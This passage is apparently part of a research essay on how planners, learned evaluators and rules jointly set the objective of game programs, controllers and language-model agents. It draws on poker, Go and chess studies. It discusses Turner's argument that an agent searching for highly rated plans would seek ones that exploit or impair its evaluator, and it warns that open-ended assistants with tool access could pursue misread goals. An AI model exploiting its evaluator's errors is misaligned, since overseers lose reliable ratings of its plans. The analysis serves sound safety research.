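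Unit tests, which check whether a program gives the expected results on selected inputs, fall in between. They are exact for those inputs but don't cover others, so a wrong program can pass. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. The limit on repeated attempts therefore applies to unit tests too.

An exact checker doesn't make the scores consistent, but it means their errors can't get a failing solution accepted. The scores only guide the search, like a classical planner's heuristic. This only works if the search runs the checker before it stops. In TreeFlex, the official tests determine the reward during training and grade the final result, but during a search the system relies on the language model to approve a solution.

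## Whose objective does the combined system pursue?

An exact checker separates the goal from the scores that guide the search. Most combined systems lack such a clean separation, and their rules, network and search can each change which option ranks highest.

### Where an objective can enter

| Source | Effect on the choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or final reward | Fixes the value of outcomes the planner reaches | Two passes end a game of Go, so even a tiny search reaches the result |
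| Evaluator's training target | Determines what the scores estimate | TD-MPC2's Q estimates the return from following the policy prior, not the planner |
| Evaluator's errors | Raise or lower the scores of particular states | KataGo's network scores a doomed ring of stones as a near-certain win |
| Prior policy | Steers the search toward moves the network already favors | The search plays Left at 100 simulations, although Right has the higher value |
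| Horizon and regularizer | Leave out later costs, or penalize departures from the prior | The waiting controller never leaves its starting state |
| Written problem | Defines success and cost | Without `(charged)` in the goal, the robot stops at the office |

Errors are listed as a source, even though nobody intends them, because a planner treats a position overrated by 0.3 exactly like one that is really better by 0.3. Anyone predicting the planner's choices therefore has to account for the errors too.

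In a game program, the rules of the game mostly determine the chosen move when the search reaches finished games or positions that the network judges well. If the network misjudges every line the search can reach, its errors mostly determine the move instead, as in the ring positions where KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The prior matters most when the search budget is small and the moves have similar values.

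In a learned controller with a short horizon, the value network usually contributes most of a plan's score. In TD-MPC2, it contributes 97% when the reward is constant. The real reward shaped that network during training, but new rewards can't correct it once its weights are frozen. If a controller has no terminal cost, the horizon can determine which objective the system pursues, as it did for the waiting controller.

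When a language model is paired with an optimal classical planner, the written problem mainly determines the objective. If the planner stops at the first valid plan, its heuristic also affects which valid plan the user gets. A tree search that relies on a language model's judgement, with no exact checker, optimizes that judgement.

### Replacing one part at a time

An engineer can test these claims by replacing one part, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the system's choices change to match the new part. The engineer will learn little from the test unless it includes situations where the rules, the value network and the prior favor different moves.

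Sandmann and colleagues ran one such test on Leela. They kept the search and the value output, but took the prior policy from the network's second-to-last layer instead of its last. The original prior worked better on puzzles that the final policy already solved. On puzzles where inner layers find the winning move but the final policy ranks another move higher, the engine needed less search with the replacement. With enough search, it also found the winning move using its original prior, so in these positions the prior mostly affected how much search was needed.

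Replacing the whole network can also leave the goal intact. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. Both the old and new networks learned to predict game results, so the new design made Leela better at the same goal, winning games.

One could test the effect of the rules by reversing the results, so that giving checkmate loses, without retraining the network. The program would probably play normal chess for most of the game, because the network would still score positions as before. It would build an attack that would win under the old rules and then avoid giving any checkmate that its search found. Trained networks depend heavily on the game they were trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's training method works for chess, shogi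 and Go, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

In a controller like TD-MPC2, the engineer could replace the predicted rewards and keep the value network Q. Suppose a robot has learned to run right for a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, so Q is about 100 while it is running right. The new rewards are 1 for each step to the left and 0 for each step to the right. With a three-step horizon, running left earns at most 2.97. If the robot would then need five steps to get back to running right, the old Q lowers the plan's score by about 4.8, so the robot keeps running right. With a 20-step horizon, running left would earn up to 18.2, easily enough to make the robot turn round.

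The following table separates experimental results from calculations and predictions:

| System | Part replaced | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Prior policy | Different amount of search needed | Observed |
| Chess program | Results of the game, reversed | Follows the new rules only near the end | Predicted |
| Controller like TD-MPC2 | Predicted rewards, reversed | Old goal at horizon 3, new goal at horizon 20 | Calculated for a simple case |
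| TD-MPC2 on HumanoidBench | Planner, removed | Average score falls from 761 to 224 | Observed |
| Language model with optimal planner | Charging condition, removed from the goal | Plan shrinks from 19 minutes to 6 | Calculated |
| Classical planners | Names in the files | Same number of problems solved | Observed |
| Python planner in the elevator domain | Heuristic | Longest plans differ (1,500 steps or 800), but all are valid | Observed |

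The lower score in the fourth row could mean either that TD-MPC2's policy has a different objective from the planner or that it pursues the same objective less well.

### Why behavior cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still can't recover R and p, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

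A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help. Suppose a system always moves to A. Three very simple pairs explain this:

- The planner always moves to A, and every reward is 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and moving to A earns 1 while everything else earns 0.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and moving to A earns −1 while everything else earns 0.

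Each of these trivial pairs of planner and reward takes little more space to write down than the policy itself, and no explanation of the policy can be much shorter. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which both the reward and the planner's use of it change sign. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the trivial ones.

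All these pairs predict the same behavior, so the difference matters only when someone uses the inferred reward for something other than predicting that behavior. An engineer who gave the sign-flipped reward to an ordinary planner would get a system that pursues the opposite of the original goal.

The paper is about inferring what people want, and nobody can read a person's planning algorithm. But a chess program's code is available, and it shows that the search favors high scores, which rules out the trivial planners.

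Even when the planner is known, its choices leave some ambiguity about the rewards. If a planner that picks the action with the higher immediate reward chooses A over B, the rewards could be 0.6 and 0.5, or 100 and 0. Access to the code helps here too, because an engineer can read the scores directly.

The code does not determine which part of the system is the planner and which is the objective. One could describe KataGo as a search that tries to maximize its network's score and succeeds, or as a search that tries to win with a faulty network and fails. Both descriptions fit the same code and moves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't imply that the agent wanted to fail, and conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply to identify the agent's objective.

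The most useful description of an engineered system depends on which parts will stay fixed. If the developers are about to retrain the network, describing the program as trying to win with bad information lets us predict that it will start saving its rings. If an opponent is attacking the current network, describing the program as maximizing the network's score gives better predictions.

### The rating or the thing rated

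Alex Turner thinks the difference between a rating and what is being rated is fundamental. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner considers an AI that looks for plans that an evaluator will rate as producing many diamonds, and argues that this AI pursues high ratings rather than diamonds. No realistic evaluator rates every possible plan correctly. If the AI searches a large enough space, it will select a plan that exploits the evaluator's errors, because that plan will get a higher rating than any plan can get by actually producing diamonds.

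Turner thinks better evaluators do not remove the problem. Even if enhanced humans could spend 5,000 years judging each plan, some plan would contain a sequence of actions that impaired their judgement and made them report an enormous number of diamonds.

This goes beyond the optimizer's curse. An agent that wanted diamonds would regard a plan that its evaluator overrated as a mistake and try to avoid it, while an agent that wanted high ratings would have reason to look for such plans. Turner does not object to planning itself. People usually consider only a few plans, Turner says, and an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid plans likely to deceive it.

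One commenter on the post replied that nobody has a safe substitute for searching for highly rated plans, so if the method works well, researchers will have to find a way to use it safely. Another asked how one would make an agent care about diamonds directly. Training could instill a slightly wrong goal just as it could produce a slightly wrong evaluator, so Turner's alternative has to solve a similar problem.

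A commenter also argued that an AI that did not search for the best plan would lose to one that did. Turner replied that the opposite is true, because an agent that searches every plan wastes effort defending its evaluator against its own search. The commenter answered that considering fewer plans reduces the risk but does not remove it, since people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. They added that a very capable AI might need to search as much as a whole society does.

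Others proposed choosing plans at random, with better-rated plans more likely to be chosen, as in AlphaZero's regularized objective. This limits the effect of small errors but does little if one plan's rating is far above the rest, because that plan will still be chosen almost every time.

Turner's description fits the code of these planners. A tree search compares numbers and has no separate step to check whether a high number is a mistake. But maximizing a rating can serve the goal well. Longer searches made Braun's program win more games, presumably because its ratings came from real results and its search sometimes reached the end of the game. The attacks on KataGo show what happens when the search can reach errors in the ratings, although in that case an opponent was looking for them. How much harm the search does therefore depends on which errors it can find, and Turner's argument alone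 doesn't determine that for a particular system.

### Training the network to imitate the search

The planner and the network have been separate parts so far, but AlphaZero's training gradually transfers the search's choices into the network. The program plays against itself, using search to choose each move, and then trains the network to predict the share of the search's visits each move received and the final result. The improved network guides the next round of searches. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, trained this way, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion (DeepMind, 2017).

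*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this method Expert Iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero's search as improving the policy by several steps at once. Training a network to reproduce the search's results is called distillation.

The position with Left and Right shows how quickly this can happen. The network first gives Right a probability of 10%, and a search with 1,600 simulations gives it 78% of the visits. If the network learns that share exactly and the values stay at 0.50 and 0.60, the next search gives Right about 95%, and the one after that 99%. The network would then choose Right without any search. The search is still penalized for departing from the prior, but the prior now comes from earlier searches. If the values ranked the two moves wrongly, the same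 process would teach the network the worse move until the results of finished games corrected the values.

Networks can play well after such training. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known work on chess without search. Its networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations. The one with 270 million parameters reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

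The rating depends heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested three of these networks against Stockfish and reported ratings between 2,403 and 2,584. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) puts the difference between ratings against human and computer opponents at about 600 points for a network of this kind.

Search still adds a lot. Braun's network gained 1,593 points from it, and a program called ChessLFM gained about 310 with 30 times the thinking time per move. Braun also trained a much smaller network to imitate the original. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, compared with 3,251 for the original, so even a large search did not make up for what the smaller network had lost.

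A chess network can get better at puzzles without getting better at chess games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, one form of self-play training raised puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9%, but left playing strength unchanged. Training on a fixed set of positions from outside the network's own games improved the network's move-by-move tactics but made its play over whole games much worse.

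None of these ratings measures coherence. In the earlier tests of Leela, much of the program's consistency came from the search, even though its network had learned from searches.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might rely on patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and processes each square of the board separately. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not.

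They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy. Then they took the internal numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run and put them into the original run. If this changed the chosen move, the network was using the information stored there. The important square was the one where the player's next move, after the opponent's reply, would land. Replacing its numbers in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

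They also found a component that carries information from this later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier given the network's internal numbers predicted the later move with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of more than one line of play, but with large differences between positions. These experiments do not show that the network scores each line and picks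 the one with the highest score, as a tree search would.

Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always determine the move. In the overlooked puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the same kind of classifier could still identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

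The training objective does not explain this caution, because the search that produces the training targets would have given the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network seems to have learned a habit of safe play that works in most games and applied it where it fails.

### Removing or replacing the planner

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can checkmate in one move. A Leela network without search gave that move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. A planner that tried each legal move and applied the rules would find the checkmate immediately. Without the planner, the rules affect the choice only through what the network learned from past games.

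The reversed-rules test would reveal this difference, because a program with search would start avoiding checkmates as soon as the engineer changed the results, while a policy network alone would play as before until someone retrained it. The network's choices reflect the objective of the searches it imitated, as well as their budget, their evaluator's errors, and habits such as the preference for safe moves.

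Replacing the planner can also change what the system pursues, because many evaluators learn to predict the outcomes of following a particular policy. AlphaZero's value network, for example, learns to predict the results of games in which AlphaZero's search chooses the moves. If a different planner uses the network, the scores still assume the original search. A planner that searches further may reach real outcomes that correct the scores, or it may reach states that the old planner never visited and the evaluator never learned to judge.

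## Is board-game search a misleading model for open-ended agents?

Much of the evidence so far comes from board games, where the rules define every legal move and determine every result. More general agents, such as an assistant that works for weeks on a loosely described project, lack most of what makes a game program's behavior easy to interpret, though some writers treat game programs as a guide to them.

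### From chess programs to general agents

The argument for using board-game search as a model of open-ended agents is that game programs play well even with unreliable evaluators. The scores from Leela's network are often inconsistent from one move to the next. With search, Leela still works towards a win against almost any defense, and a beginner can predict the result of a game without predicting a single move. If a simple search can reach one outcome this reliably with inconsistent scores, a stronger planner might pursue other outcomes just as steadily.

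Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, but that if people can't see the self-defeating mistakes a powerful machine still makes, it may make sense for them to treat it as having coherent preferences. A beginner playing Leela is in this position. The argument fails once someone finds the mistakes, as researchers did with KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups.

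One speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, and that people wrongly place it in the AI that decides and acts. It is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that leaves out the catastrophic ones, even for a system that only prints plans for people to carry out. Chess is a partial counterexample. Programmers specified a search for superhuman chess plans long ago, and those plans are harmless because they contain only legal chess moves.

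In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a coauthor argues that long-range planning requires coherence. The utility function that fits most systems' behavior mostly concerns details close to the system in space and time, but a system that makes and executes long-term plans has to behave roughly as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant outcomes. A commenter replies that it is a big step from having preferences and long-term plans to being a single-minded maximizer.

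Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, they hold that an AI has no wants but that people can reason about it as though it did. The post questions whether people should reason this way, though it accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed.

*Chess bots do not have goals* objects to generalizing from chess to the wider world. Many utility functions favor the same legal chess moves, but only a few would produce behavior outside the game that looks like trying to win. Training has no mechanism for producing those few, and any part of the network used to model the outside world is wasted. For example, a chess program does nothing to stop someone from overturning the board. A commenter replied that the concern is about general systems, which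 developers will not train on one narrow domain. This reply is fair, but it also means that chess programs are weak evidence for the concern.

### Rules, results, moves and endings

Exact rules let a search try a move, see precisely what follows and take the move back. Nobody has an exact simulator of an office or a negotiation, so a planner there needs a learned model, and it may choose a plan because the model mispredicts the outcome. Fast, exact simulators also reduce the time and hardware needed for training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as the reward. Their simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one processor. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189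 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

In a board game, the final reward is set from outside, so the goal is the same for every search budget and every version of the network. An assistant has to work out its goal from a request, and two readings of the request can lead to opposite choices, as the delivery robot's two problem files did.

When the set of moves is known, a program can consider every option. No-limit poker already makes this difficult because a player can bet almost any amount. Programs therefore plan for a short list of bets, and they used to treat any other bet as a similar one on the list. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, compare this to treating a bid of $101 in an auction as $100. They found that opponents can exploit this rounding badly. Adding the actual bet to the game tree and solving again from there worked far better.

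That repair is possible because the rules of poker still determine what an unlisted bet does, but an agent using the web may meet options whose effects no rule describes. If a language model proposes five actions, the planner's choice shows only how it ranks those five, not whether it would have ranked an omitted action higher.

A definite end gives the planner a fixed time at which to compare plans. The toy theorem depends on this because it assigns value only to the final state. A planner whose task has no end needs a horizon, and a moving horizon can make it postpone a useful action forever, as in the waiting-controller example. An assistant with no final deadline faces a similar problem when choosing between finishing today's report and building a tool that would speed up next year's reports. The better choice depends on how far ahead the assistant should look, which the user may never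 have said.

### When the past matters

In chess, the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow from it. In games with hidden information, the best move can also depend on options that a player has already turned down.

Brown and Sandholm show this with a game called Coin Toss. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. This player can either sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it shows heads and losing $0.50 if it shows tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side. The first player loses $1 if the guess is correct and gains $1 if it is wrong.

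If the second player always guesses heads, the first player can average $0.75 by selling when the coin lands heads and playing on when it lands tails. If the second player always guesses tails, the first player can average $0.25. The second player does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. Playing on is then worth as much as selling, whichever way the coin lands, and the first player averages zero.

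If the two sale prices are reversed, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the coin, the guesses and their payoffs stay the same. Only the value of selling has changed, and selling is no longer possible when the second player has to guess.

Knowing the odds of heads and tails isn't enough to determine how the second player should guess. When both play optimally, the first player plays on equally often with heads and tails, so any guess, or any mixture of guesses, has a 50% chance of being right. But only one mixture prevents the first player from profiting by changing strategy, and a search that considers only what can still happen cannot identify that mixture.

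The second player also has to guess differently at times when exactly the same situation recurs. This would look inconsistent to someone who tests revealed preferences by looking at single choices, so the tester has to measure how often the player makes each choice.

Uncertainty about the current state also "completely destroys the proof" of the toy theorem, as Wentworth and Lorell put it.

### Correct choices that do not fit together

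*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler game to show that individually correct choices can combine into a bad strategy. The first player secretly picks heads or tails. Then both players see a random event, such as a red or blue light, and the second player picks heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the picks match and loses one if they differ.

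The color doesn't affect the payoffs. The second player is safe with any plan that picks heads half the time on average over the two colors:

| Second player's plan | Heads under red | Heads under blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the color decide | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Red from the first plan, blue from the second | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The first two plans are optimal. Against the third, the first player can win an average of 0.5 points per game by always picking heads. A program that solves the whole game again after seeing the light could end up with the third plan, because it may take its choice under red from one optimal plan and its choice under blue from a different one.

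Šustr and colleagues found this fault in Online Outcome Sampling, a search algorithm that concentrates its simulations on the player's current situation. Its developers had shown that it converges to an equilibrium as search time increases. In this game, after a million iterations, a perfect opponent could gain only about 0.001 points per game against each strategy the algorithm computed, but 0.17 against the combination the algorithm would play. The researchers chose starting values that made the solutions likely to differ, so the experiment shows that the fault can occur but doesn't measure how often.

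An algorithm is sound if, over any number of games and against any opponent, it does at least as well on average as a fixed equilibrium strategy would. In games with full information, a program is provably sound if each of its choices belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that is optimal from every position, including those that good play never reaches. This is why a chess program can safely start a new search after each move. In games with hidden information, the same condition does not guarantee soundness.

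An opponent can exploit a program even if its choices all fit one optimal plan. Šustr and colleagues describe a program called PlayCache, which picks heads the first time it plays and remembers the color of the light. From then on, it picks heads under that color and tails under the other. These choices always fit an optimal plan, but an opponent who knows the program can predict its first pick and win the first game. After that, the two colors balance out, so PlayCache loses only that one point on average, however long the series.

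Šustr and colleagues prove that a program has a guarantee from the first game onward if it follows a single equilibrium chosen before play begins. PlayCache instead settles on its plan during play, though someone who saw only the record of its choices could not detect this.

### Safe re-solving

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) explains how a program can follow one equilibrium without storing all of it. In its rock-paper-scissors example, the first player has secretly chosen, and the second player believes that each choice is equally likely. Every reply is then worth zero on average, so a program that solves the game from this point might always play rock. An opponent who notices can win every time by playing paper.

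Their solution is to keep a short summary of an earlier strategy for the whole game. For each hidden situation the opponent might be in, such as each poker hand, the summary records the highest payoff the opponent could expect after deliberately reaching it. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, this value is 0 for all three choices. If the player always chose rock, the values would become 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so the opponent could profit by playing paper.

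When the program reaches a decision, it builds a modified version of the remaining game. In each hidden situation, the opponent can either continue or stop and take the recorded value. The program solves this game and plays its own side of the solution. Because the opponent can always take the recorded value, the solution never lets the opponent get more than that by continuing. Burch and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent can win against a strategy than against an equilibrium strategy.

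*Student of Games* (2021) describes continual re-solving, which repeats this procedure at every decision, as the counterpart of ordinary game search. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus used forms of it. Unlike a fresh chess search, the method must store what the opponent could have gained in situations that may not have occurred.

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in a simplified version of Texas hold'em. Their starting strategies treated similar hands alike by sorting them into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The table gives the exploitability of each strategy, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand:

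| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy, no further search | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Best version with estimated values | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Unsafe re-solving assumes that both players have followed the starting strategy so far. It often works better than the basic safe method, but with 30,000 groups it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as it was without further search. The method in the last row replaces the recorded values with estimates of what the opponent would get under perfect play. It gave the best results but loses the guarantee, because the outcome depends on how accurate the estimates are.

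The safe method guarantees only that the strategy gets no worse. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) points out that the starting strategy may already solve the modified game, even if it sometimes makes a plainly bad move. Its method requires the opponent to enter every hidden situation with at least a small probability, so the solution has to play well in all of them. This reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases.

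### Strong play without a guarantee

Safe re-solving becomes impractical when there is too much hidden information. In two-player Texas hold'em, the program has to consider at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, where each player sees only part of the board, the equivalent number can reach 10^18.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) nevertheless presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game. Obscuro keeps a list of the positions that fit what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each search. It leaves out positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this omission is not always sound in theory.

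Obscuro's evaluator is also wrong for the game, because it uses Stockfish's scores, which are computed as if both players could see the whole board. In Coin Toss, an evaluator given the result of the toss would score every guess as a certain win for the guesser. Obscuro's search partly corrects for this, because within its tree it must use the same strategy in all positions a player can't tell apart. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program.

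Stratego has over 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which trains one network to guess the opponent's pieces and another to choose moves and predict results. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements, plays out the candidate moves and adjusts its policy slightly toward the moves that did well. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

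Hidden information therefore no longer prevents superhuman play or the steady pursuit of a win. However, winning a match against one opponent doesn't establish soundness, which concerns play against the worst possible opponent. Ataraxos's human opponent had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses, but the opponents that beat KataGo came from long automated training.

### Unlimited practice

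Self-play lets a program experience the consequences of its choices millions of times. It works less well when information is hidden, because strategies can cycle, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Sokota and colleagues prevent this with regularization, which discourages extreme policies. They start with strong regularization and large updates, then reduce both during training.

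Self-play gives a program practice only in the situations it creates, which may be why KataGo misjudged rings of stones. An assistant has a harder problem, since it can't repeat a conversation with a client a million times or unsend an email. It may have to get a task right on the first attempt, using habits it learned on other tasks.

### Errors in longer tasks

If long tasks made language models pursue the wrong goal more steadily, repeated attempts at the same task should fail in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

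error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually running each task at least 30 times.

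The share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Variance still made up a clearly higher share of error in attempts of above-median length, although their average accuracy was similar. Length may not be the cause, since a model that has gone wrong may also take longer.

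Larger models did not solve the problem. Among the Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned what to minimize sooner than they learned to minimize it reliably.

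A model can perform better than another even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if two models both have a variance of 0.1, that is 25% of the error for a model with a total error of 0.4, and 50% for a better model with a total error of 0.2.

This also does not measure coherence as defined here. Random slips could give an agent high variance even if its goal is fixed, and an agent with no stable goal could repeat the same factual mistake every time. The results are evidence that these models' failures on long tasks did not mainly come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, because bias is defined only relative to a correct answer. On safety questions without fixed options, the researchers could measure only how much the answers differed, which also grew with reasoning length.

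Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. A game program can average its simulations in a similar way because it returns to the same position for each one. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset the world, so random errors can accumulate unless something corrects them.

### Which tasks resemble games

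Real tasks have these features to different degrees:

| Feature | Formal proof | Tested code | Robotics | Open-ended assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules to simulate | Yes | Mostly, by running the code | Approximate | No |
| Result set from outside | Yes, once someone states the theorem | Partly, by the tests | By a reward that designers write | Often unclear |
| Full information | Yes | Mostly | Limited by sensors | No |
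| Known set of moves | Fixed rules, unlimited steps | Any edit | Known motor commands | No |
| Definite end | When the proof passes | When the tests pass | Depends on the task | Often none |
| Unlimited practice | Yes | Largely | In simulation | Very limited |

Search can favor overrated plans in all of these tasks, because this requires only an evaluator that makes errors and a search over its scores. The risk is probably greater in open-ended work, where there are more possible plans and fewer exact results to correct the scores.

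The steadiness of game programs carries over much less reliably to open-ended agents. Search helps game programs pursue a win because it reaches results that don't depend on the evaluator's estimates. Proof search also reaches such results, and tests provide them for the code behaviour they cover. In robotics, the real outcome can correct a plan, but sometimes only after the plan has caused damage. An assistant that searches over its own judgements may have nothing else to correct it, so more search could make it better at pursuing a misreading of the request.

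Open-ended agents also lack the restriction that makes chess programs harmless. A chess program searches only legal moves, whereas an assistant with access to email, money and other software can include all of these in its plans. Anyone generalizing from board games is therefore likely to overestimate how steadily an open-ended agent pursues one goal and underestimate the harm it could do.
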